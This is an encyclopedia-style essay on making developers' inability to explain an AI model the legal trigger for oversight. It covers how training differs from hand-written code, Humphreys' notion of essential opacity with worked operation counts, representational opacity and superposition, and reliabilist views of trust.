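# Opacity to developers as the trigger for AI oversight

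## What would it mean to regulate AI by its opacity to developers?

An opacity trigger is a legal rule that would place an artificial intelligence (AI) system under oversight when its developers do not understand how it produces its behaviour. A trigger is the condition that determines whether a law applies to a system, as distinct from what the law then requires. Existing laws mostly use other conditions, such as what a system is for or how much computation went into building it. But the worry behind an opacity trigger is common. Programmers used to write the rules a computer followed, but the developers of most current AI systems do not, and much of the case for supervising those systems starts from that fact.

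Opacity has other senses too. A company may keep a program's workings secret, or a program may be too complicated for a layperson. In *Opacity* (2021), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman distinguishes both from a third case, machine-learning techniques whose results are difficult or impossible to explain in a way people can follow. A court can order a company to disclose a secret program, and an expert can explain a complicated one, but neither remedy helps if even the expert who built the system cannot explain its results.

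### How people write software and how training sets numbers

*AI is not software* (2024), by the AI policy researcher David Manheim, describes how ordinary software is made. A person decides what the computer should do, works out the steps and writes them in a programming language. Programmers also use unit tests, small checks written in advance, to confirm that a piece of code returns the expected result in particular cases. If a payroll program underpays people who worked on a public holiday, a programmer can find the line that deals with public holidays and correct it.

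Hand-built programs can be very elaborate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched six to eight moves ahead and scored the positions it reached using more than 8,000 features. Andrew Tutt (2017) points out in *An FDA for Algorithms* that people chose and weighted most of those features by hand, and he compares the machine to a Swiss watch.

A neural network comes about differently. Developers choose an architecture: an arrangement of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by certain numbers, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function. The numbers are the learned parameters, also called weights, and they usually start out random. Training then repeats a short cycle. The computer runs the network on an example and measures the error with a formula called the loss, L. It works out, for every parameter, which small change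 would reduce the loss, and makes that change. In symbols, each cycle replaces the list of parameters θ with

θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss in each parameter and η is a small step size. Developers write this procedure and pick the data. At no point does anyone write a rule for the task itself.

Tutt's example is the spam filter. A programmer may suspect any e-mail that mentions a Nigerian prince, but can hardly say how much weight to give the phrase relative to the rest of the message. A learning algorithm calculates those weights from mail that people have already sorted. Given enough raw mail, it can also identify which signals matter, including misspellings such as "via6a" that no programmer specified.

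Developers can read every parameter in a finished model but may still be unable to say what rule the parameters implement. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) concludes that even when a system's creators can examine its source code, architecture, trained parameters and data, understanding how these combine into a decision may remain difficult or impossible. Each parameter multiplies a single signal, but the signal's meaning depends on the parameters in earlier layers, and its effect depends on those in later ones. Paul Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a language model's parameters may have no individual meaning at all, because they give positions along axes that match no human concept such as "year of invention". The problem gets worse with scale, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts the largest current models at hundreds of billions or trillions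 of parameters.

An early public example came in 2011, when IBM's Watson, a question-answering machine that combined hand-built parts with learned weights, played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". Tutt recounts three possible explanations: Watson gave little weight to category names, some American towns are called Toronto, and Watson may have failed to connect Chicago's airports with the Second World War. The programmers did not really know which was right, and they had no ready-made way to prevent the mistake from happening again, because there was no line of code about cities to correct.

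### Is a trained model software?

Manheim concludes from such differences that people should stop thinking of AI as software. He grants that software creates and runs the model, but software also stores and displays wedding photographs, which nobody calls software. The model is a huge set of numbers that no human chose or even looked at, and it has no specification that it could fail to meet. When it misbehaves, developers rarely go back to the training data and training algorithm, the nearest things it has to source code. Instead, they train it further or change how they prompt it.

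One of the readers who objected to *AI is not software* in the comments insisted that a running model is "quite literally executing code", and that plenty of ordinary software also contains data nobody wrote by hand, fails for reasons nobody wrote into its instructions and has no adequate tests. The same reader noted that engineers can write unit tests for a model if they fix the random seed and the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. This is a fair answer to *Brokerage in the Black Box*, which lists the non-reproducibility of sampled outputs as a source of opacity. But engineers can make an output repeatable without understanding it, so randomness is not the main source of opacity.

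A more useful reply is that engineers can read the code that multiplies the matrices, but not the matrices themselves, which are big tables of learned numbers. Another commenter compared calling an AI system software to calling a human being chemistry, which is true, but people can seldom explain what a human does at that level. David Manheim accepted the comparison in a second post, written with help from the AI researcher Abram Demski, and conceded that in this sense he had been wrong. He now describes deep learning as a new layer on top of software, as software was a new layer on top of hardware, and suggests the name "deepware".

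The distinction between an AI model and an AI system shows where regulators would have to look for opacity, though the names themselves matter little in law. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. Their operational definitions describe a model as trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The opacity is in the model, but oversight might apply to the whole system, most of whose other parts an engineer could read.

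### Opacity as a reason, as a duty and as a trigger

Opacity can do several jobs in a law, and an argument that supports one of them need not support the others.

Opacity can be a reason to regulate AI. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that if people cannot tell why a system that governs them acted as it did, even its accurate decisions will look arbitrary to them, and its authority will suffer. That may justify a law, but it doesn't settle whom the law covers. Legislators set a drinking age because they worry about immature judgement, but the bartender checks a date of birth. Similarly, a legislature worried about opacity could regulate every model above a certain size.

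Opacity can also give rise to a duty to explain. The usual example is the European Union's data protection regulation of 2016. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it provides for a "right to explanation" for consumers who face a decision based on data processing, though lawyers dispute how far the right goes and whether anyone can enforce it. The same work reports that the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues suspect a double standard, since human decision-makers often cannot explain themselves as well as people demand of machines. Some duties may be impossible for any developer to meet. Weitzel doubts that anyone can comply with the EU AI Act's demand for documentation on the "relevance of the different parameters" if the parameters have no separate meaning.

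The remaining use of opacity, and the one at issue here, is as a trigger for oversight. A developer who cannot explain a system would breach a duty to explain, but under an opacity trigger that inability is not a breach and only means that the law applies. What the law then requires, such as testing, a licence or an outside audit, is a separate choice. The trigger depends on whether developers understand the system, not on whether users or the public do, so a system that only its developers understand would fall outside it.

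### Three versions of the trigger

How much ignorance should count? The proposal can take a broad form, an intermediate one and a narrow one.

Under the learned-parameters version, a system is covered if any of its parameters were set by training. This version tests how developers made the system, using learning as a proxy for their not understanding it. It is attractive because a regulator could usually apply it by asking whether anyone fitted numbers to data.

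The present-opacity version covers a system only if its developers cannot now explain how its learned parameters produce its behaviour. This version comes closest to the worry behind the idea, but it makes a system's legal status depend on what particular people understand at a particular time. An unchanged system could fall outside the law because its developers had learned more about it. If one firm copied another's model, the identical copies could have different legal status because one firm understood the model better. The law would also need to define what counts as an explanation, since almost every developer can say something about why a model works.

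The essential-opacity version covers only parameters that nobody could explain. The name comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls opacity essential when the inquirer's nature makes it impossible to remove. Several writers believe that large models are like this, or nearly so. *Brokerage in the Black Box* calls their opacity structural and enduring, and Manheim expects deep learning models to remain more complex than humans can fully understand even where efforts to interpret them succeed. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) separates opacity in practice from opacity in principle and finds both in virtually every system that developers train on large datasets. It argues partly that training can set portions of the program without a human overseeing the process or knowing which elements came from people and which from the data.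 That doesn't seem enough to show opacity in principle, because people can work out how something functions without having observed how it formed, as William Harvey did with the circulation of the blood.

Moving from a broader version to a narrower one can only remove systems from coverage. The two narrower versions apply only to systems with learned parameters, and any system that nobody could explain is also one its developers cannot explain now.

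The writers who come closest to this view each add another condition or stop short of a legal rule. Tutt proposes a federal agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before sale. The agency could sort algorithms by predictability, explainability and general intelligence, and scrutinise only the "most opaque, complex, and dangerous types". This is the present-opacity version with danger added as a condition. On his sample scale, a "white box" follows fixed instructions, and a "grey box" varies in its behaviour but people can easily predict and explain it. A "black box" is difficult or impossible to predict or explain, and two more speculative levels sit above it.

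A post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, uses wording even closer to this trigger. It also starts from medicines, which doctors prescribe without always knowing how they work because testing has probably exposed the hidden dangers. It concludes that an AI system should be rigorously tested before sale, at least if it cannot "show its work" to, at a minimum, the people who designed it. That condition correctly focuses on whether the designers understand how their system works, but it appears only as a remark within an analogy, and the post doesn't say who would judge their understanding.

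Official documents lean towards the learned-parameters version. In its 2023 white paper, the UK government defined AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptive systems infer patterns from data, often ones people cannot easily discern, which can make the logic of their outcomes hard to explain. The Law Gazette read the definition as identifying systems prone to outcomes that are hard to explain by logic and that may depart radically from their designers' intentions. But adaptivity is only half of the definition, and the white paper expressly avoids a rigid legal definition and treats explainability separately, as a principle for regulators to apply. Weitzel's survey of 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies found that 17% mention a specific method, such as neural networks or machine learning. One Australian text in his appendix describes systems that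 generate outputs "without explicit programming". Opacity is not one of the elements he uses to classify the definitions.

Matt O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, opposes using opacity as the default trigger for regulation. He considers whether definitions of AI should cover only complex modern systems, whose logic he calls convoluted and opaque, or classical algorithms as well. He accepts that the narrower scope is easier to enforce and comply with, but recommends a broad default, which regulators should narrow only where enforcement requires it or where the harm is specific to complex systems.

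### Five test systems

Five examples, from the wholly hand-written to the mostly learned, make it easier to see what each version would cover.

The benefits rule is a program that decides whether a household qualifies for a payment. Officials set the conditions, such as an income limit that rises with the number of children, and a programmer writes each one as an explicit instruction, so the program contains no learned parameters.

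The credit scorecard estimates the probability p that a borrower will default, using logistic regression, a standard statistical method:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)).

The x's are facts about the borrower, such as income or missed payments, and a computer fits the b's to records of past loans. There might be a dozen b's, and each is the change in the log-odds of default when its x rises by one unit and the other x's stay fixed.

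The chess program uses minimax search. It looks several moves ahead, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. People wrote the formula that scores the positions at the end of the search and set all its weights. Giraffe, a 2015 program that Tutt describes, instead learned its scoring function by playing against itself.

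The spam filter is a small neural network. It counts how often each of 1,000 words occurs in an e-mail, feeds the counts through one layer of 50 units, and outputs a probability that the message is spam. Training fits its 50,101 parameters to mail that people have labelled.

The agent is built on a frontier language model, one of the most capable of its time, with hundreds of billions of learned parameters or more. Ordinary software around the model lets it run programs, search the web and send messages, and feeds the results back to it. A user gives the agent a goal in plain language, and the model's outputs determine the steps the agent takes.

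## When is a computation opaque, and when is it essentially opaque?

The term "essential opacity" comes from a debate about computer simulations that had little to do with machine learning. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". Humphreys (2009) replied in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that they raise at least four. He began with opacity, the problem that scientists now depend on calculations no person can follow.

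Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process at t. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X could never know all those elements, because of the kind of thing X is. One unknown element is enough in either case, so transparency is a demanding standard. How demanding it is depends on how one specifies the agent, the time, the process and the relevant elements.

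### Filling in the definition

Because both definitions are relative to an agent, the same program can be opaque to a lawyer and transparent to the programmer who wrote it. Schliesser (2026) applied the idea to language models in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*. One reader objected that refrigerators and phones were just as mysterious to most people. Another replied that laypeople's ignorance is irrelevant if the relevant experts can trace a failure to its cause. Under an opacity trigger, the relevant experts are the developers. But philosophers have not agreed on which agent to use as the standard. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that Humphreys allows for artificial agents as well as human ones, while other writers consider only humans, or only particular people with a stake in the system.

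Only the definition of ordinary opacity mentions time. People learn, so a process that is opaque to X this year may be transparent to X next year. San Pedro (2024) explains in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that the definition of essential opacity does not need to mention time because essential opacity depends on X's capacities, which he assumes do not change.

San Pedro also stresses that the definitions apply to processes, so an equation or a file of code is not opaque in itself. A trained network takes part in at least two processes, training and running, which can differ enormously in length. To classify one e-mail, the small spam filter needs about 100,000 multiplications and additions, which a person could check in 28 hours at one per second. Training also involves working out how to adjust each parameter, and one pass through 10,000 labelled messages takes roughly 3 billion operations,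 which would take 95 years to check at the same rate. An opacity trigger concerns how learned parameters produce behaviour, so running is the process that matters.

Humphreys says only that the "epistemically relevant elements" of a process depend on what kind of process it is. He compares this to a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs to see a step that another skips as trivial.

### Checking one token by hand

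Suppose that every arithmetic operation counts as a relevant element. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some signal and adds the result to a running total, which makes about two operations per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that comes to

2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations.

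A person who checked one operation per second, without sleeping, would need more than 4,400 years to check a single token, and a page of text contains several hundred tokens.

Humphreys had this sort of impossibility in mind. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes an earlier book in which Humphreys imagines slowing a computation until a person could examine each step. The computation would then be transparent, so Humphreys concludes that the need for speed is the underlying cause of the opacity.

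But a person couldn't check every step of a conventional weather simulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes how modellers treat a storm as a continuous fluid, represent it at separate points in space and update the values in small time steps. A global grid with cells 10 kilometres wide, stacked in 100 layers, has about 510 million cells, because the Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres. At only 280 operations per cell, one time step takes as much arithmetic as the token did, and a ten-day forecast in ten-minute steps needs 1,440 of them.

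Even the hand-written chess program takes too many steps for a person to check by hand. If each position allows about 30 legal moves, looking three moves ahead for each side leads to 30⁶, or 729 million, positions. At one position per second, checking them would take 23 years. The number of steps therefore doesn't distinguish programs with learned parameters from hand-written ones.

### Which steps matter?

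In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys never settles what an element is, and that both obvious choices cause problems. If the elements are a few large pieces of a simulation, a scientist can know what each one produced, so the simulation is not opaque. Nobody can know all the elements if they are single additions, but it is doubtful that every addition matters.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, treat a computation as an argument whose steps justify its result. They propose that a process is opaque to X if X lacks access to some of those steps and cannot check them all. In their example, running a program that only prints "hello world" is not opaque to someone who knows the processor's circuits, because that person can justify every step. Beisbart thinks this proposal escapes the dilemma, because nobody can check a large simulation by hand, however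 one divides it into steps.

However, Durán and Formanek also allow shortcuts. Someone who understands a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits, may accept its output without looking inside. The same permission seems to extend to larger operations. A developer who understands matrix multiplication could treat each matrix product as one step, which would reduce the 140 billion operations behind a token to perhaps several hundred. The developer could read that list in an afternoon and still not know why the model produced that token.

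In the chess program, only a small fraction of the 729 million positions are relevant to confirming that the chosen move is best by the program's own scoring. It is enough to check one good answer by the program to each possible move by the opponent, and one good reply by the opponent to each possible move by the program. Each set ends in 30³, or 27,000, positions. With the right list, a person could check both sets in about 15 hours instead of 23 years.

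Checking every step of a computation does not guarantee understanding either. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has verified every calculation in a simulation but may still not see which earlier values made a later one come out as it did, or what would have happened if one of them had been different. He also gives a real example, the British climate model HadCM3, which predicted that sea levels would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. In one sense, scientists know why the model gave this result, because they know the starting conditions and the equations and can gather evidence that the computer solves them well. But it is extremely difficult to say how the result would change if the model treated clouds differently. Beisbart therefore defines opacity by how hard it is for people to know and understand why a method gives the results it does.

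Beisbart later applied this to AI in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026), concluding that opacity in Humphreys's sense affects some machine learning but is only one cause of what people complain about. Another cause is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. This seems more likely to explain the difference between a language model and a weather simulation, whose programmers know which numbers stand for pressure and which for humidity. Not knowing what internal states stand for is representational opacity, and it could remain even after a person had checked every calculation.

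### Degrees of opacity

If opacity is a matter of difficulty, it comes in degrees. San Pedro reaches the same conclusion from Humphreys's definitions, because agents differ in what they know and processes differ in how much there is to know about them. On his account, an agent can make an essentially opaque process less opaque, but not below a level set by the agent's capacities.

He tests this on a pendulum of length L. If θ is its angle from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity, its motion obeys

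d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

Modellers usually have a computer solve this numerically, in many small steps. For small swings, though, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and replacing one with the other gives an equation that a student can solve on paper:

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t),

where θ₀ is the angle at which the pendulum starts from rest. The opacity seems to have gone. San Pedro considers the objection that the result is no longer a computer simulation, and the further one that the expert knowledge behind the shortcut may be opaque too, so that the opacity has only moved. There is also a price in accuracy. At 10 degrees the substitution is wrong by about half a percent, but at 90 degrees it is wrong by 57%. A developer who swaps a large model for a simple approximation makes a similar trade, and ends up with a different system.

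If opacity is a matter of degree, it is an awkward trigger for oversight, because a law either applies or does not. Legislators can set a threshold, as they do with speed limits, but they need a unit for measuring how difficult a computation is to understand, and none of these philosophers offers one.

### Causes other than human limits

*Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes opacity to developers' neglect of good software engineering, not to human nature. Durán and Formanek, who discuss this view in Julian Newman's work, answer that good engineering also creates opacity, because engineers deliberately hide low-level details from people working at a higher level. A more basic difficulty is that engineers can divide the code around a model into modules, but training does not have to arrange the learned parameters in the same way.

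In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Ramón Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity, including some in machine learning, is not caused by an agent's limitations and would remain if they were removed. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent. Suppose a program adds two numbers, stores the total and erases the numbers. If the total is 7, even the most intelligent observer would need a record of the numbers to tell whether they were 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) criticises Humphreys on similar grounds, arguing that overcoming an agent's limitations is not always the best way to deal with opacity.

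If Alvarado is right, a regulator might find opacity in a system without first asking who is looking at it, which would make a trigger much easier to apply. Greif, by contrast, holds that opacity is essential only so far as a particular agent has no realistic way past its real-world constraints. His account does seem to handle the case of the erased numbers badly. But a running language model is not much like that case, because its developers can record every intermediate value and repeat the calculation. They have the information but cannot make sense of it, which looks like a limitation of the agent.

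### Trust without transparency

Durán and Formanek think people can justifiably believe the result of a computation without surveying the computation, although the need to justify such beliefs is the usual reason given for surveying one. They defend computational reliabilism, the view that a belief based on a computation is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. They name four sources of evidence for reliability, none of which requires anyone to follow every step: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

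Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and argues that it requires more than accuracy. His example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When Wu and Zhang randomly shuffled the labels, its average accuracy fell to 48%, as it should if the network had found a real pattern. Durán still judges the network unreliable because high predictive accuracy does not establish that the categories have any scientific merit.

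Humphreys objected that counting successes is not enough, because a single terrible error can undermine trust without noticeably changing the success rate. Durán illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its flight in 1996. Its guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which was too small to hold it. Engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight. Durán replies that such errors happen when some indicator of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and that formal verification would have caught this one.

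The reply is persuasive for Ariane, where engineers knew how large a 16-bit integer can be, but less reassuring for learned models. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that these models are often very accurate in training conditions and then fail unexpectedly in the real world. Schliesser adds that investigators may be unable to work out afterwards which internal states caused a bad output, so they learn less from each failure.

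Computational reliabilism doesn't defeat the case for an opacity trigger, because if trust rests on tests and track records, somebody has to examine them. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* makes the same demand of anyone responsible for a computer's results, because errors can have serious moral and legal consequences. But a consistent reliabilist would want tests and track records for readable software too, since the Ariane rocket blew up even though engineers could read every line of the module.

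### When the agent is a company

So far X has mostly been one person with a pencil, but the developers of large models are companies. Humphreys says that no group of humans could reproduce such computations in practice either. But if a group has a record of every intermediate value, its members can check different operations at the same time. A company whose 5,000 employees did nothing else would take 324 days to check the computation for one token, and a million people would take 39 hours.

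A company can run the same calculation on a second machine, with separately written code, and quickly compare all 140 billion results. It is debatable whether the company then knows those results. A similar debate followed Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, in which a computer checked more than 1,000 configurations. Thomas Tymoczko held that nobody could survey the proof. Beisbart recounts Paul Teller's answer that Appel and Haken had surveyed it with a computer's help.

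If Teller is right, the arithmetic of a language model is not essentially opaque to its developer. One could object that tools are not part of X, and that the second computer only adds another process nobody can follow. Humphreys has some sympathy for this objection, since he compares the limits on human calculation to our inability to see atoms. But physicists know a great deal about atoms through instruments, and a law that ignored a company's instruments would be based on what a developer could know without tools, when real developers have them.

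The phrase "impossible, given the nature of X" is hard to apply to a company. Durán and Formanek show that much depends on the kind of impossibility. If it means a logical contradiction, then probably nothing is essentially opaque, since a person living for 5,000 years involves no contradiction. If it refers to X's essence, someone has to say what that essence is. They settle on a common-sense reading that limits X to finite time, space and mental capacity. That works for human beings, whose capacities are roughly fixed. But a company can hire people, buy computers and invent new methods, so it has no fixed nature of this sort. "Impossible for the company" then has to mean either impossible with its present resources, which is just present opacity, or impossible with any method anyone could ever devise.

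### What the trigger would cover

The five test systems show what follows if the law keeps the lone human checker and counts operations.

| System | Learned parameters? | Work behind one output | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits rule | No | About 10 operations | 10 seconds |
| Credit scorecard | Yes | About 30 operations | 30 seconds |
| Chess program | No | 729 million positions | 23 years |
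| Spam filter | Yes | About 100,000 operations | 28 hours |
| Agent (one token, 70 billion parameters) | Yes | 140 billion operations | 4,400 years |

Only the agent has both learned parameters and a calculation too long for a person to work through in a lifetime. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but the calculation would still take a person centuries. The trigger does not cover the chess program because the program has no learned parameters, although its search would also be hard to follow. It does not cover the spam filter because a person could work through the filter's calculation, even if its developers don't know what its 50 hidden units respond to.

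This version of the trigger is in effect a size limit. A 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year contains 288 million seconds, enough to check one token from a model with 144 million parameters at one operation per second. A regulator could apply the rule by counting parameters, without asking what the developers understood. A developer could take a system out of the rule's scope only by replacing the model with a smaller one, because the number of operations is fixed and people do not get faster at checking them.

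If the checker is instead a company with computers, the trigger covers none of the five, because the company can verify all the arithmetic.

The relevant elements might be whatever a person would need to grasp to understand the output, rather than operations. The agent might then be essentially opaque, and perhaps the spam filter too, but nobody has shown this for either. Showing this would take an argument about every method of explanation that people might ever invent. Writers who call the opacity of large models permanent are making a prediction. It may well be right, but a regulator would need proof before relying on it against a company that disagreed.

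Essential opacity does not change over time, so if somebody managed to explain such a model, the explanation would show that it had never been essentially opaque. This would create a legal puzzle, because the regulator would never have had authority over the model.

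## What is representational opacity, and do learned parameters have it?

Representational opacity means not knowing what a system's internal states stand for. It affects a language model far more than a weather simulation. Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) developed the concept in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* while trying to explain how the economic and cultural sides of big data affect each other. This is Rafael Alvarado, not the Ramón Alvarado who argued that some opacity has nothing to do with the observer's limits.

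A network's states, often called activations, are the values it computes from a particular input, whereas its learned parameters stay the same for every input. A developer can interpret a parameter only as well as the states it connects. Suppose that in the small spam filter the parameter linking the word "prize" to hidden unit 31 is 0.8. A developer can see that the word raises the unit's value and, after reading all 1,000 parameters that feed the unit, might guess that the unit responds to words about money. In the middle of a language model, the states at both ends of a connection lack labels, so a developer can learn very little from the parameter between them.

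### What a network's developers have and lack

Some writers classify opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls it shallow when only the people affected don't know what a system does, standard when its analysts don't know either, and deep when the analysts cannot possibly know. A network's opacity to its developers is standard or deep under this scheme, but the scheme doesn't identify what the developers don't know. To identify that, it helps to classify opacity by what is unknown.

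Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification only partly isolates representational opacity. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, summarise her three sources of opacity as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at the scale of application. A network's developers have the code and can read it, so the first two don't apply to them unless they built their product on another company's closed model. Their not knowing what the learned parameters mean falls under the third, which Burrell attributes to a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and the way people reason and interpret. This category combines a system's size with the lack of known meanings, though a system can have one without the other.

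In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in programs. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware and data. A network's developers can have a good deal of run transparency if they keep records, which can reveal errors that reading the code would not, such as bits flipped by cosmic rays in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes. The developers also have a kind of structural transparency, since they can trace an image through every neuron of a small network. They know the learning algorithm but not the algorithm the network learned, so they can't say why it classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

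That is close to representational opacity but not quite the same. Someone might know that one state tracks rhyme and another tracks metre, but not how the network combines them to write a sonnet. Facchini and Termine distinguish these gaps as two forms of semantic opacity. Content opacity is being unable to say what the stored information means, and inferential opacity is being unable to make sense of the steps that manipulate it. Logicians have a standard way of matching the symbols in a rule-based system to things in the world, but the parameters of a deep network have no standard interpretation. Their values are simply the ones that keep prediction error low.

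Facchini and Termine distinguish semantic opacity from access opacity, which is not knowing where an element is or what role it plays. A network's developers can locate every parameter but usually can't state its role. Facchini and Termine also describe link opacity, which arises when a system conveys too little about the phenomenon scientists use it to study. How much link opacity developers face depends on the phenomenon and on what people already know about it. These terms aren't used consistently. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) uses "semantic opacity" for a problem with outputs, which scientists may be able to translate into their own concepts only by relying on theories about the thing they are investigating.

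The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes how a network learns from what it has learned. Developers know the rule that adjusts the network's parameters, though they can't follow its course through millions of steps, and they know what the inputs and outputs mean. They often don't know which patterns in the data the network relies on. Researchers can sometimes find out, as the physicist Spencer Chang and colleagues did in a 2018 experiment. They trained networks to distinguish traces of a hypothetical particle from background events, then reweighted the data so that one physical quantity carried no information, and measured how far performance fell. For one version of the particle, removing the information about mass destroyed the network's ability to make the distinction. For another, the network kept some of that ability until the physicists also removed the information about a quantity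 related to the angles at which particles flew off.

The physicists learned what the networks relied on without learning what any internal state stood for. They also had the advantage of working with simulated data and already having names for the quantities worth removing. Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, interpret Boge's second dimension as the inscrutability of weights and activations, but that inscrutability is representational opacity. The difference matters for judging explanations. Gim, in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, argues that many existing explanation methods leave the structure of what a model has learned largely unresolved.

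### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is one reason the numbers are hard to label. It occurs when a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions.

Take a layer with two units, whose state is a pair of numbers, and suppose it keeps track of three features of an e-mail: whether it mentions money, whether it sounds urgent and whether it is in French. Two features could have an axis each, but three can't. The layer can instead give each feature a direction, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

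money = (1, 0)

urgency = (−1/2, √3/2)

French = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Each of these vectors has length 1. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Money and urgency give −1/2 + 0 = −0.5, as do money and French. Urgency and French give 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5.

If the features are present with strengths a, b and c, the state of the layer is

(a − b/2 − c/2, (√3/2)(b − c)).

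The first coordinate mixes all three. A value of −0.5 could mean urgency at full strength, French at full strength, or both at half strength. A value of 0.5 could mean money at half strength, or money and urgency both at full strength. Choosing different axes doesn't help. An axis that responded only to money would have to be at right angles to both urgency and French, and no direction in a plane is at right angles to two vectors that point along different lines. The next layer's parameters have the same problem. A parameter that multiplies the first coordinate by 2 contributes 2a − b − c, so it has no single meaning either.

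The network can still read each feature by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero. An e-mail with only the urgent feature gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which become 0, 1 and 0, the correct values. An urgent e-mail about money gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are read at half strength. If all three features are present at full strength, they cancel out and the state is the same as for an e-mail with none of them. The scheme therefore suits features that rarely occur together. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of e-mails, only about 1% of e-mails with any of these features have more than one.

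The layer is opaque because training produces the directions without a list of what each one represents, and researchers who want that list have to reconstruct it. The geometry alone wouldn't make the layer opaque, since an engineer could write the same scheme by hand and anyone with the list could decode it. A network can also be representationally opaque without superposition, if its states track patterns people have no concept for. Fazi's *Beyond Human* (2021) describes deep learning as computation no longer constrained by human modes of representation.

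### Do the numbers stand for anything?

Not knowing what a state stands for seems to presuppose that it stands for something. A sceptic could say that a representation is a tool people use to think about the world, and that a network's numbers represent nothing until somebody uses them that way. On this view, the numbers would have no hidden meaning for developers to be ignorant of.

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes things that stand in a representational relation from representation in a functional sense, which it uses for patterns of activation in brains and neural networks. A legislature would need only the functional sense. It could say that a state represents urgency if the state rises and falls with the urgency of the message and the rest of the network uses it accordingly. Developers can test that without settling the philosophical question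 of what representation is. If a state tracks nothing that can be named, they still can't explain the system's behaviour by saying what the state means, and the trigger concerns that inability.

### Evidence from outside the model

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through opaque models is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about. She rejects the idea that scientists who use opaque models give up such understanding, and thinks philosophers have worried too much about how models work internally.

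She starts with a model whose every step is easy to follow. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin stayed put when as few as 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. But the model showed only how segregation could arise, and researchers did not find even limited evidence that a similar preference for like neighbours drives it in real cities until the 1990s.

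Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles, and doctors might use it to spot skin cancer. Extensive evidence already links a mole's appearance to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to what doctors understand, at least for white skin, on which its developers mostly trained it. A second, Deep Patient, was trained on the records of about 700,000 people and predicts 78 conditions, but its link to the causes of disease is weaker. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

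The remaining network guesses sexual orientation from faces. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly identified the gay member of a pair 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape orientation, although they acknowledged that the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating-site pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

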